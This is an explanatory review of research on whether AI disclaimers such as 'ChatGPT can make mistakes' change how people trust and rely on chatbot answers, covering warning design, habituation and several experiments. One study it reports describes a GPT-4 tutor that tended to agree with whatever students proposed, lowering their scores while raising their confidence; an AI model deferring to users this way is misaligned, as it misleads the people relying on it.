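# Do disclaimers on AI outputs change how people rely on them?

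## What is an AI disclaimer, and what would it mean for one to work?

An AI disclaimer is a notice, shown with an AI system or its output, that the system may be wrong or that people should not use it for certain purposes. The best-known one appears under the text box of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

Companies post such notices because large language models, the programs behind chatbots, occasionally generate false text that looks exactly like true text. The models generate text from patterns they have learned from huge amounts of existing writing, and the result might include a wrong date, an invented quotation or a reference to an article that does not exist. This kind of error is usually called a hallucination. A confident tone doesn't help readers spot one. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page for users, lists "Confidence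 isn't reliability" among the product's limitations.

So users have to catch some errors themselves, and a disclaimer is the usual way to tell them this. It is hard to tell whether disclaimers change what users do, partly because "disclaimer" can refer to several different things and there are several things it could mean for one to "work".

### The forms a disclaimer takes

The disclaimer under the chat box stays the same whatever the user asks. *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, by the software developer Willison (2023), quotes an earlier version, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison thought this clearly inadequate because anyone who has spent time with ChatGPT knows there is a lot more to it than that. The present version is shorter and adds an instruction to check. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat* offers designers a similar example, a February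 2024 screenshot of Hugging Face's chatbot HuggingChat with the notice "Generated content may be inaccurate or false". Such notices are now close to standard. In January 2026, ngrato opened a ticket, *Disclaimer*, to add an "Assistant can make mistakes" notice to Mozilla's software. The task had top priority even though ngrato had not yet found any official wording for the notice.

A disclaimer of this kind is a general warning. It is the same for every answer, so readers can't use it to tell which answers are doubtful. A specific warning, such as a note that a chatbot often gets train times wrong, concerns one item or a kind of task on which the system tends to fail.

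A disclaimer can also appear within the answer, as in "I am not a doctor". The model generates these words, so whether they appear depends on the question and on who seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models, collected 35,055 answers to mental-health questions and found that 11% included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The rate was 14% when the question came from a supposed patient or caregiver and 6% when it came from a supposed clinician. It followed no clear pattern across model families or generations, although other audits of medical answers have found a decline over the years. Advice to consult a professional was far more common, appearing in 85% of answers. Such advice resembles a disclaimer but may not work as one, because someone can book an appointment and still believe every word of the answer.

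Some products show a warning to new users. *Appendix 2*, a collection of early ChatGPT notices, reproduces a screen that new ChatGPT users saw in 2023. The screen described the service as a "free research preview" that might "occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information", and added, "It is not intended to give advice." HuggingChat's sign-up screen, another of Microsoft's examples, mentioned "known problems such as biased generation and misinformation" and warned against high-stakes uses. Both examples are old. Users typically see such a screen once, perhaps years before an answer misleads them.

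The longest and least visible disclaimers are in the terms of use. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, people agree to use output at their "sole risk", not to rely on it "as a sole source of truth or factual information", and to check its accuracy before using or sharing it. OpenAI also caps its total liability, as far as the law allows, at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a comparison of providers' terms, found similar clauses elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, provides its services "AS IS" and for use "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK". Replit, a coding service, warns of "errors, inaccuracies, or omissions" and disclaims responsibility for any resulting loss.

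Microsoft went further in its Copilot assistant's terms of October 24, 2025, which included the line "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only," as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. After users noticed and shared the phrase, Microsoft conceded in April 2026 that it needed updating, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*.

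Help pages use gentler language and give more practical advice. OpenAI advises people to use ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source". OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* adds that an answer with links can still misreport the linked pages, so readers should open them. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* tells users not to rely on Claude as their only source.

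An AI label, by contrast, is a notice that AI produced a piece of content, or that the other party in a conversation is an AI. It carries no information about accuracy. The labeling rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act require companies to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). In practice, one line often combines both kinds of notice. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) tested one on survey respondents that began "This app uses AI" and ended "Double-check for accuracy!" If people behave differently after reading such a notice, it is hard to know which half caused the change.

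### Trust and reliance

Whether a disclaimer works depends on how people behave, but it is easy to measure their attitudes instead. The standard distinction comes from Lee and See's 2004 review covering autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, namely how far a person expects the system to help when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. With a chatbot, that mostly means how far they expect it to be right. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the system's answer changes what the person decides or does. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator who trusts a machine may not have time to switch it on, and a student may copy a chatbot's answer despite distrusting it because an essay is due soon.

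Overreliance means following an AI answer that is wrong. Lee and See describe a similar case in which the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Underreliance means rejecting an AI answer that is right and would have helped, much as operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, and *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (Microsoft, 2024) defines it the same way.

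Lowering users' trust does not necessarily improve their reliance. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a user accepts every answer. That makes ten cases of overreliance and none of underreliance. A disclaimer then makes the user warier, and they reject 30 answers at random. On average, they will reject 27 correct answers and three wrong ones. Overreliance falls from ten cases to seven, but underreliance rises from none to 27, and the user is worse off unless they have a better source for those 27 answers. The disclaimer has changed the user's calibration, which Lee and See define as the match between someone's trust and the system's real capabilities, but not their resolution, which is how finely their trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A user who expects this chatbot to be right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated but may still be unable to identify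 any of its errors.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers, warn against inferring appropriate reliance from trust ratings, since someone can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Counting how often people agree with the AI has a similar flaw, because a person who already knows the answer will agree with a correct AI without relying on it. Most of the experiments in the review therefore have people answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then revise if they like. The informative cases are those where the person and the AI start out disagreeing and one of them is right. These cases show whether people who began wrong switch to good advice, and whether people who began right reject bad advice.

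Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Between 63% and 71%, depending on the topic, trusted chatbot information at least somewhat on elections, health, legal matters, climate change and public services, though only 16% to 24% trusted it "very much". For advice on personal relationships, 38% trusted chatbots at least somewhat. Chatbots ranked below experts and online search, but above newspapers, television and social media. They also ranked below friends and family on every topic except climate change.

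The survey's figures for chatbot use are probably too high, because respondents came from Prolific, an online panel whose members are likely to be more comfortable with technology than the general public. Some 93% of respondents had tried a chatbot and about two thirds used one at least weekly, compared with 58% and 35% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite. The trust figures may well be too high too, because the odds of trusting chatbots were three to five times as high among weekly users as among other respondents.

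Many people have this trust even though they know the systems make mistakes. Of the 1,503 Americans whom Kelley and colleagues surveyed in May 2025, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Among those who gave a usable answer about checking results, three quarters said they did so at least some of the time. However, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. The two surveys put different questions to different people, and both rely on self-reports, so neither is a good measure of how often people check.

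### From doubt to action

Blanchard and colleagues divide what happens after someone reads an AI answer into steps. The person may doubt the answer, or at least see that it needs checking. They may then try to verify it against another source. That check may or may not find the error, and the result may or may not change what they do.

Suppose a traveller whose passport expires in four months asks a chatbot whether she can use it to enter a certain country. The chatbot says yes, as long as the passport is valid on the day she arrives, but the country actually requires six months' validity. She notices the usual disclaimer about checking important information below the answer and, because the holiday matters to her, searches the web. The top result is an old forum post by someone who got in with three months left, so she concludes that the chatbot was right and books the trip. The disclaimer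 made her doubt the answer and check it, but she made the same booking she would have made without it and is now more confident in the wrong answer than she was before.

Even a successful check may not change what she does. She might find the six-month rule on the government's page and travel anyway because the ticket is non-refundable. The notice can also lead her away from a correct answer. If the chatbot gives the correct rule, the notice might make her doubt it, and she might believe the forum post instead. People also skip steps, rejecting answers without checking them or using answers they doubt.

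So evidence about one step does not carry over to the next. If a warning makes people more sceptical on a questionnaire, that is evidence only about doubt, which the traveller had plenty of. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all studies measure reliance, while few directly measure doubt or checking. Of the remedies they reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. It also matters what prompts people to check. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or clashes with what they already know. Those prompts are unlikely to catch errors that look fine.

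Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, which advises its own and other product teams, divides the job in a similar way. It presents a framework from Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil's *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (2025) with three separate goals: give users a realistic picture of the system, signal when they should verify, and make verification easy. Disclaimers appear only among the means to the first. Other devices, such as highlighting uncertain words or supplying sources, are meant to show the traveller which answer to check and help her check it. According to the framework, many such measures can backfire, so teams should test them on real users.

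### Three accounts of what disclaimers do

On the most favourable account, disclaimers calibrate trust. People tend to believe fluent prose more than they should, and new users have no track record to go by, so a short, always visible reminder lowers their expectations to roughly the right level. The reminder doesn't have to identify the bad answers, because users know which of their questions matter. Someone who wants a film recommendation can ignore "Check important info", and someone asking about a drug dose should not. People do seem to think along these lines. One of Ryser and colleagues' 192 participants said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave a figure of 70 or 80% for when the answer had to be correct. Since the line imposes almost no burden, it might be worth having even if it prompted one useful check in several hundred answers.

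A less favorable account is that people ignore disclaimers, and have reason to. Most of them already believe that AI makes mistakes. The same disclaimer appears under right and wrong answers, so it cannot by itself help anyone tell them apart. Checking also takes time that the chatbot was supposed to save. One respondent told Kelley and colleagues, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Those researchers, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings, at least for regular users. Their respondents disliked general statements about mistakes and preferred direct advice to double-check, though that doesn't mean they would follow it.

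The most suspicious account is that disclaimers mainly move responsibility onto the user. On this view, it hardly matters whether anyone reads them, because the company only needs to be able to point to the notice afterwards. The line under the chat box is then the visible part of the terms of use, where "Check important info" becomes a contractual duty to evaluate and "can make mistakes" becomes "sole risk". That would explain why the wording is so general, and how a company could describe an all-purpose assistant as entertainment. It also fits Blanchard and colleagues' observation that the organisation that posts the disclaimer also markets the system, and that the marketing can suppress the doubt the disclaimer is supposed to raise. Blame can also shift in public opinion without a court ruling. When a lawyer filed cases invented by ChatGPT in 2023, many people argued that the lawyer should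 have read the warning on the page, according to Willison.

These accounts can all be true of the same disclaimer because they concern different moments: what a newcomer expects, what a regular user still notices, and who bears the loss after something goes wrong. Someone could learn from a disclaimer in their first week that chatbots invent things, stop noticing it by the third month, and still see it cited in a lawyer's letter two years later. It could also affect how they use answers to medical questions but not recipes. A disclaimer's effect can also differ from its purpose. A legal department's attempt to limit claims might get people to check answers, while limiting claims might be the only effect of a warning that a design team wrote in good faith.

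The strong forms of these views do conflict, though. If regular users no longer notice the disclaimer, it cannot be what keeps their trust at the right level. If it does lead people to catch errors, then users get something in return for the responsibility they take on, and it is too harsh to say that the disclaimer only protects the company.

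## Do people notice a standing warning, and does repetition wear it out?

People have to notice a disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." before it can lead them to check anything. Safety researchers have studied for decades how labels on chemicals, medicines and machines fail, whether because people don't notice them or at a later step, and security researchers have since done the same for on-screen warnings. Much of the argument that people ignore AI disclaimers relies on this older work, so it matters how well the findings apply to AI.

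### From seeing to acting

Warning researchers often use the Communication-Human Information Processing model, or C-HIP. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a version in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who has to notice it, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to comply and finally act. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) splits noticing into switching attention to the warning and keeping it there long enough to take the warning in. A failure at any stage can prevent the later ones. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) adapts the model to computer security and treats it as a checklist for finding faults, because people sometimes skip or repeat stages.

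The line under a chat box is likely to have trouble getting noticed. Wogalter and colleagues list features that make a warning stand out, including large bold print, strong contrast, colour, borders and pictures. The line typically has none of these, and it sits below the text box while the user is reading the answer above. Cranor puts security messages on a scale from active ones, which interrupt people and may block them until they respond, to passive ones, which are easy to ignore. The line is at or near the passive end. The padlock icon that browsers used to show for a secure connection was similarly passive. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports that Whalen and Inkpen tracked the eyes of 16 people who were browsing normally, and none of them looked at the padlock.

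Anyone who reads the line "can make mistakes" will understand the words. But Cranor separates understanding a warning from knowing what to do about it, and the line offers little help with the second. According to Wogalter and colleagues, a good warning has a signal word such as "CAUTION" and explicitly states the hazard, what could happen and how to avoid it. For a chemical, they prefer "Severe lung injury can result" to "You could be injured", and "can make mistakes" is closer to the vaguer version. A more explicit line might warn that the chatbot can invent a court case or get a drug dose wrong, but it would be hard to put that under every answer, because it wouldn't be relevant to a question such as how long to boil pasta.

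Getting people to believe the warning is probably the easiest stage, since many people in Kelley and colleagues' survey already believed that chatbots are sometimes wrong. But people can believe this without doubting the particular answer they are reading.

Motivating people to check answers looks harder, because checking takes time now and the harm it might prevent is uncertain. Wogalter and colleagues report that people who have been injured by a product, or know someone who has, say they will take more precautions, while familiarity with a product tends to lower the danger people see in it. Chatbot users can easily become familiar with the tool without ever knowingly being harmed. If five of their last hundred answers were wrong and they caught none of them, all hundred will have seemed right.

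### What repetition does

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. The standard explanation is that the brain stores a rough model of what it has seen and compares each new sight with it. If the two match, the person automatically pays less attention. Attention recovers somewhat after a break, so a test lasting one afternoon cannot show how much of the effect remains the next day. Most early studies of security warnings had this problem.

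*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two longer experiments. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half changed at each showing. One of these might appear with a warning symbol, then on a red background, then jiggling or growing larger.

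Participants' eyes rested on an image 9.1 times on average on the first day and about 7.4 times by the fifth. Activity in the visual areas of the brain also fell as warnings repeated, and in an earlier experiment the same group had found a steep drop at the second viewing. Attention only partly recovered overnight. When the warnings' appearance changed, eye fixations still fell from one showing to the next, but by about a third less than for the fixed warnings.

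Fifteen people is a small sample, even with many observations from each, and 160 security warnings in half an hour is far more than people see outside a scanner. A drop in eye movements also doesn't show that anyone behaved less safely, so the second experiment measured behaviour. Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and asked students to download and rank three apps a day for 15 weekdays, supposedly to study how people rate apps. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, including permission to delete their photos and to charge purchases to their credit card. They also knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that asked for these.

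Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part for at least seven days. They saw just under five permission lists a day, and more than a third of the lists included a forbidden item. At first, students rejected 87% of the risky apps, whether their warnings always had the same design or kept changing. After three weeks, those who saw the same design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing warnings rejected 76%.

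Habituation may not explain the whole decline, since the students could also have become bored with the task or noticed that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. But those explanations apply to both groups, and the groups still ended up 21 points apart. This is fairly strong evidence that repeating the same design in itself makes a warning less effective, at least among students doing a chore for credit.

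Habituated people can also miss a change in what a warning says. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed online workers the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then altered its text. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. If regular chatbot users respond similarly, those who have used a product longest may be the last to notice when a company improves the wording of its disclaimer.

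### Warnings that people heed

People do not ignore all computer warnings. Akhawe and Felt used data from Firefox and Chrome to see what people did after more than 25 million real warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. They looked at three kinds. A malware warning appears before a site that may install harmful software, a phishing warning before a site that imitates another to steal passwords, and an SSL warning when the browser cannot confirm that a site is what it appears to be. Users could click past any of these warnings, and the table gives the share of warnings for which they did.

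| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six, most people turned back. These figures come from people who had agreed to share data with the browser makers and were browsing as usual, which makes them more convincing than laboratory results. In one laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt discuss, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click past a warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

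The successful warnings had two advantages over a line under a chat box. They filled the page, so users had to make a choice before continuing, and they were nearly always right. Akhawe and Felt considered the rate of false alarms for malware and phishing negligible. SSL warnings were far less reliable, so clicking past them may often have been sensible. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular sites using SSL triggered false warnings because they were badly configured.

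There are also signs of fatigue in the data. In Chrome, the most common SSL error made up 56% of SSL warnings, and users clicked past it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked past 57% of those. Users also dismissed the most common error faster. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign that frequent warnings wear people out. The pattern is consistent with that, but they did not control how often anyone saw each error. People might click past expired certificate warnings less often because they are more surprising, since they can appear on a site that worked last week.

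The 37-point gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings may also not be due entirely to Firefox's design, which included a picture of a policeman. Chrome did not let users click past warnings on some important sites, and Akhawe and Felt calculate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points. Chrome also did not save users' earlier decisions, so someone who visited the same misconfigured site every day saw the same warning each time.

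Extra clicks did not seem to deter people much from bypassing browser warnings, which is relevant to products that make users press "I understand" before they begin. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Firefox required three clicks to bypass an SSL error, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click whatever they have to, though they did not design the study to test this.

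A laboratory experiment by Egelman and colleagues compared active and passive warnings directly. Sixty people received fake shopping emails and saw a phishing warning if they clicked the link. Among those who saw a warning, 90% fell for the phishing with Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% with its active warning and none with Firefox's active warning. The groups were small and the warnings differed in other respects, but the gap is large. A line under a chat box is also a passive warning.

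### From browsers to chatbots

Habituation to AI disclaimers is an inference from these other kinds of warning, though it seems a reasonable one. The line under the chat box always looks the same, requires no response, and may be in a heavy user's view hundreds of times a week. Participants in Vance and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, had to rate each warning or decide whether to install an app. Habituation can also spread between notices that look alike, so even a new user may already have spent years ignoring small grey text.

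An important limit of the comparison is that the app store's fixed warnings kept the same design while the list of permissions changed, so students who stopped reading missed information they needed. A general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" never changes, so someone who has read it once misses nothing by not reading it again, provided they remember it when they need it.

Wogalter and colleagues allow that a familiar warning can still bring a hazard to mind when people no longer pay it much conscious attention. In *When Tuning Out Helps*, Guo, Mudgal and Sikolia (2025) similarly suggest that viewers of short videos may "tune out the label but not the risk" when they see misinformation labels, though they have only pilot data so far. If they are right, eye tracking would underestimate a disclaimer's effect, because users could stop looking at it and stay just as careful.

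Habituation is also easy to confuse with never having seen the notice. If regular users can't recall a notice's wording, either could be the reason. A notice that people have never seen needs a better position or a bolder design, while one they have grown used to needs variety.

Varying a warning works best when the content changes. Wogalter and colleagues describe an experiment with alcohol labels in which people who saw a rotating set of warnings learned more about the hazards than people who saw a single label. A chatbot could similarly warn about invented references one day and outdated prices the next. Changing only the colour might get users to glance at the warning again, but they would learn nothing new from it.

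More intrusive warnings also have drawbacks. Cranor argues that frequent, active warnings about minor hazards can teach people to ignore them, along with similar warnings about serious hazards. She thinks a passive notice may be better when most users can do little with the message. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong and a full-page warning appears before every answer. Nineteen times out of 20, the warning would interrupt someone who was about to read a correct answer, and users would probably soon treat it as Chrome users treated SSL errors. The malware warning could be intrusive because the browser had a list of dangerous sites and showed the warning only on those. A company with only a general warning has no such list of dangerous answers. If it must choose between a notice that people overlook and an intrusive warning that they learn to dismiss, the small line at the bottom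 is not obviously a mistake.

### Where the notice appears

Moving a warning is one of the few changes a company can make without annoying anyone very much. Wogalter and colleagues conclude that warnings work best close to the hazard in both time and space. In one study they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were working with. In a chatbot's answer, the hazard is the sentence that gives, for example, the dose or the deadline. A disclaimer at the bottom of the window is close to where the user types the next question, not to that sentence.

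Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, are a more serious case. Gregory reported in the Guardian in 2026 (*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*) that they carried no disclaimer when they first presented medical advice. Users saw one only if they clicked "Show more", and it appeared below all the additional advice in smaller, lighter type, according to the version in the Irish Examiner. Google had said that the Overviews would tell people "when it's important to seek out expert advice". Anyone who read only the first few lines would never have seen the notice, so the later stages of the C-HIP model don't apply to them.

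Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-computer interaction at MIT, told Gregory that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and make people engage more critically. That is plausible, but the Guardian's finding was about where Google put the notice, not what readers did or would have done with a disclaimer at the top. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* that some Overviews had lost their "AI Overview" label on desktop computers but kept it on phones. The label is not a disclaimer, but readers who don't know that AI wrote a summary have less reason to wonder about its errors.

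*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) directly compared disclaimer positions in an exploratory study of 52 people, most of them highly educated. Each read about ten short paragraphs of advice on medicine, finance or AI. A paragraph had no disclaimer, a disclaimer at the end in normal or bold type, or a banner above it, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The bold version averaged 3.40, the banner 3.26 and the normal type 3.23, and the differences were not statistically significant.

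The paragraphs without a disclaimer averaged 3.12, so people reported moderate influence from a notice that wasn't there. This suggests that the question measured something other than the notice's effect. In the AI paragraphs, the banner scored lowest, at 3.11 against 3.12 for no disclaimer, which Todkar sees as possible "banner blindness". Such a small difference isn't evidence that people overlooked the banner, and the study didn't record whether anyone looked at it. The study also doesn't settle whether position matters, and Todkar leaves the effect of repeated exposure to future work.

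### When a disclaimer sounds honest

People may overlook the disclaimer, but a user could also read, understand and believe it, and still end up trusting the chatbot more.

A used-car seller who points out a scratch on the door becomes more believable when he says the engine is fine, because he could have kept quiet about the scratch. Advertisers hope for the same effect when they admit a small weakness in a product, a technique persuasion researchers call a two-sided message. Similarly, someone who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" may conclude that the company is candid, or that the system knows its own limits and would say so if it were unsure. The second conclusion is the dangerous one, because the line appears whether or not the answer is wrong.

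A disclaimer may increase trust by making the AI seem aware of its limitations. This hypothesis is reasonable but has very little evidence behind it so far. One participant in Todkar's study commented that the disclaimer had this effect and increased their confidence in the information. Todkar calls the pattern a "transparency paradox", but the support for it is a handful of open-ended comments. The trust ratings don't show it. Paragraphs about AI averaged 3.84 out of 5, about the same as those about finance and below those about medicine, but these averages compare topics and don't measure the effect of adding a disclaimer.

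There are also reasons to think the effect is weak for the standard line. The car seller's admission is persuasive because it looks voluntary, but nearly every chatbot has a disclaimer, and many readers will assume that a lawyer asked for it. The scratch is also separate from the engine, whereas "can make mistakes" is about the answers, which are what the user wants from a chatbot. An admission within an answer, such as "I'm not certain of this date", is more like the seller's remark and might do more to raise trust in the rest of the answer.

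If some users take the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, the effect will be hard to see in averages. Suppose a notice makes 20 people in a hundred warier and another 20 more trusting by the same amount. Average trust would not change, and a researcher might reasonably conclude that nobody had read the notice.

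## Does a general warning change whether people follow AI advice?

The most direct way to test a general warning is to give two groups the same AI advice, show the warning to only one group, and compare how many people in each follow the advice. Several research teams have run experiments roughly like this. Two used ChatGPT's own warning and found no detectable effect on what people decided or concluded. Others used different warnings and tasks, and some of them found that warned people followed wrong advice less often.

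### Tests of ChatGPT's own line

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short patient cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with their choice and explained why the other diagnosis was correct. They could keep their answer or switch. For one group, the feedback came with a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

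Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (1 would mean no difference), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of diagnoses change without a warning, that interval corresponds to between about 8% and 32% changing with one. The trial found no evidence that the warning had an effect, but it can't rule out that the warning halved or doubled the rate of switching, so it doesn't show that the warning failed.

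The students also kept their own diagnosis about 85% of the time after reading the AI's argument against it. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with these students was already near a "behavioural floor", so a warning could hardly lower it further. They cite the students' average weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their first answer towards an adviser's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). It was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis. The comparison is rough because researchers mostly use weight of advice for numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way. A student choosing between two diagnoses either switches or doesn't, so the 0.15 is essentially the same figure as the roughly 15% of cases in which students switched.

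A bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. The advice was therefore never clearly right or wrong, so switching showed neither overreliance nor good judgment. The trial could not have detected whether the warning made students better at telling good advice from bad.

The warning may have led some students who would have rejected the AI's advice anyway to explain why they disagreed. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning gave an explanation, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. This is weak evidence, because a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if the warning had no effect.

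The other direct test used an opinion article. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, the first of which divided 603 US adults into six groups of about 100. Most groups read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article on request, and the header named it as the author for most readers. One group saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

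People who read the article agreed with the theory more than people who read an unrelated piece about a retiring radio host. The disclaimer did not significantly change either their agreement or their trust in AI. Spearing and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. For agreement, the data were 5.78 times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one, which counts as moderate evidence of no effect. For trust, the figure was only 1.57, which is close to no evidence either way, so the experiment leaves open whether the disclaimer made people a little warier of AI.

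Another group read a much fuller warning before the article. This 174-word warning explained that AI systems pick up human biases from their training data and can't tell accurate content from inaccurate content when they generate text. It lowered people's trust in AI, but they still agreed with the article about as much as people who had read no warning.

The second experiment, with 620 people, used more blatant errors. The new article gave seven arguments for the theory, citing invented experts and statistics. The advance warning was also longer, at 301 words, and said that AI tools can invent this kind of evidence. The warning again lowered trust, but its effect on agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The Bayes factor in favour of no effect was only 1.40 this time, so a modest benefit is quite possible.

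A third approach was to debunk the article afterwards. Readers learned, in 77 words, that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that the theory's critics say it mostly benefits the wealthy. Debunking significantly reduced the article's influence, but only advance warning and debunking together lowered agreement to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of people who had never seen the seven arguments. Spearing and colleagues found no significant difference between debunking and explaining when they compared the two directly, so the results don't establish that debunking works and explaining doesn't.

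Debunking also requires knowing what is wrong with the text, and a company that knew which of its chatbot's answers were false would presumably correct them instead of adding a note. Reading an essay on tax policy is also very different from asking a chatbot a question and acting on the reply. These participants hadn't asked ChatGPT for anything and had no decision to make.

### Where a warning seemed to help

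Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), tested a disclaimer in an upper-year database class at a Canadian university. Of the 219 students enrolled, 199 completed an assignment for bonus marks, with help from a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They answered the first question alone, then talked to the tutor and could revise their answer. For some students, the tutor ended every response with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

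The question was hard for both the tutor and the students. Students could select any of five options, including "None of these", and the tutor tended to go along with whatever they proposed. As a result, consulting it lowered the average student's score by 0.10 out of a possible 1, yet students' confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. They had started out sceptical, rating their trust in the accuracy of chatbots at an average of only 3.15 out of 7.

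Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't, and changed fewer of their selections (1.04 on average, compared with 1.26). The paper concludes that disclaimers "improved learners' performance on the task" and recommends them as an easy way to reduce overreliance. But neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.06 for marks and p = 0.19 for changes). The result is encouraging, but citing it as proof that disclaimers work overstates it.

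The clearest difference was that students who saw disclaimers wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words against 22 for the rest (p = 0.03). Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimers encouraged students to add explanation and detail. That seems plausible, since some disclaimers said the tutor might not know the student's context. If so, students responded by giving the tutor more information, which is useful but is not the same as checking its answers.

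The researchers told the model to end each response with a disclaimer, so the two groups used tutors with different instructions. Having to mention its limitations in every message might also have made the model answer more cautiously. If so, the effects of better advice would be attributed to the disclaimer. No student mentioned the disclaimers in their comments. Several asked for citations or other help with checking, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes in exam answers would be the tutor's fault.

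Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, provide firmer positive evidence from three experiments with a much simpler task. Participants pretended to be clinicians and judged whether images of tissue showed a fictional disease. The diagnosis depended only on whether the image contained more dark cells or more light ones. An "AI" recommendation appeared above each of the first 60 images. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same 60–40 split between colours. Participants then classified another 25 images without the AI.

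In the first experiment, with 175 university students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and told a third nothing about accuracy. Both statements give the same general information, without identifying which recommendations to doubt. On images where the AI was wrong, the error rate was 29% among students told nothing about accuracy, 20% among those told "80% correct", and 13% among those told "20% wrong".

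Only the difference between the uninformed students and the "20% wrong" group was significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. By then, the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more, while the "20% wrong" group had stayed cautious. The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either of the others. So, contrary to the paper's abstract, the experiment doesn't establish that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy.

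Afterwards, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The uninformed group guessed 22% on average, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either other group's guess, yet they followed the AI's errors the most. Warnings may therefore work more by reminding people at the right time that an AI makes mistakes than by informing them of it.

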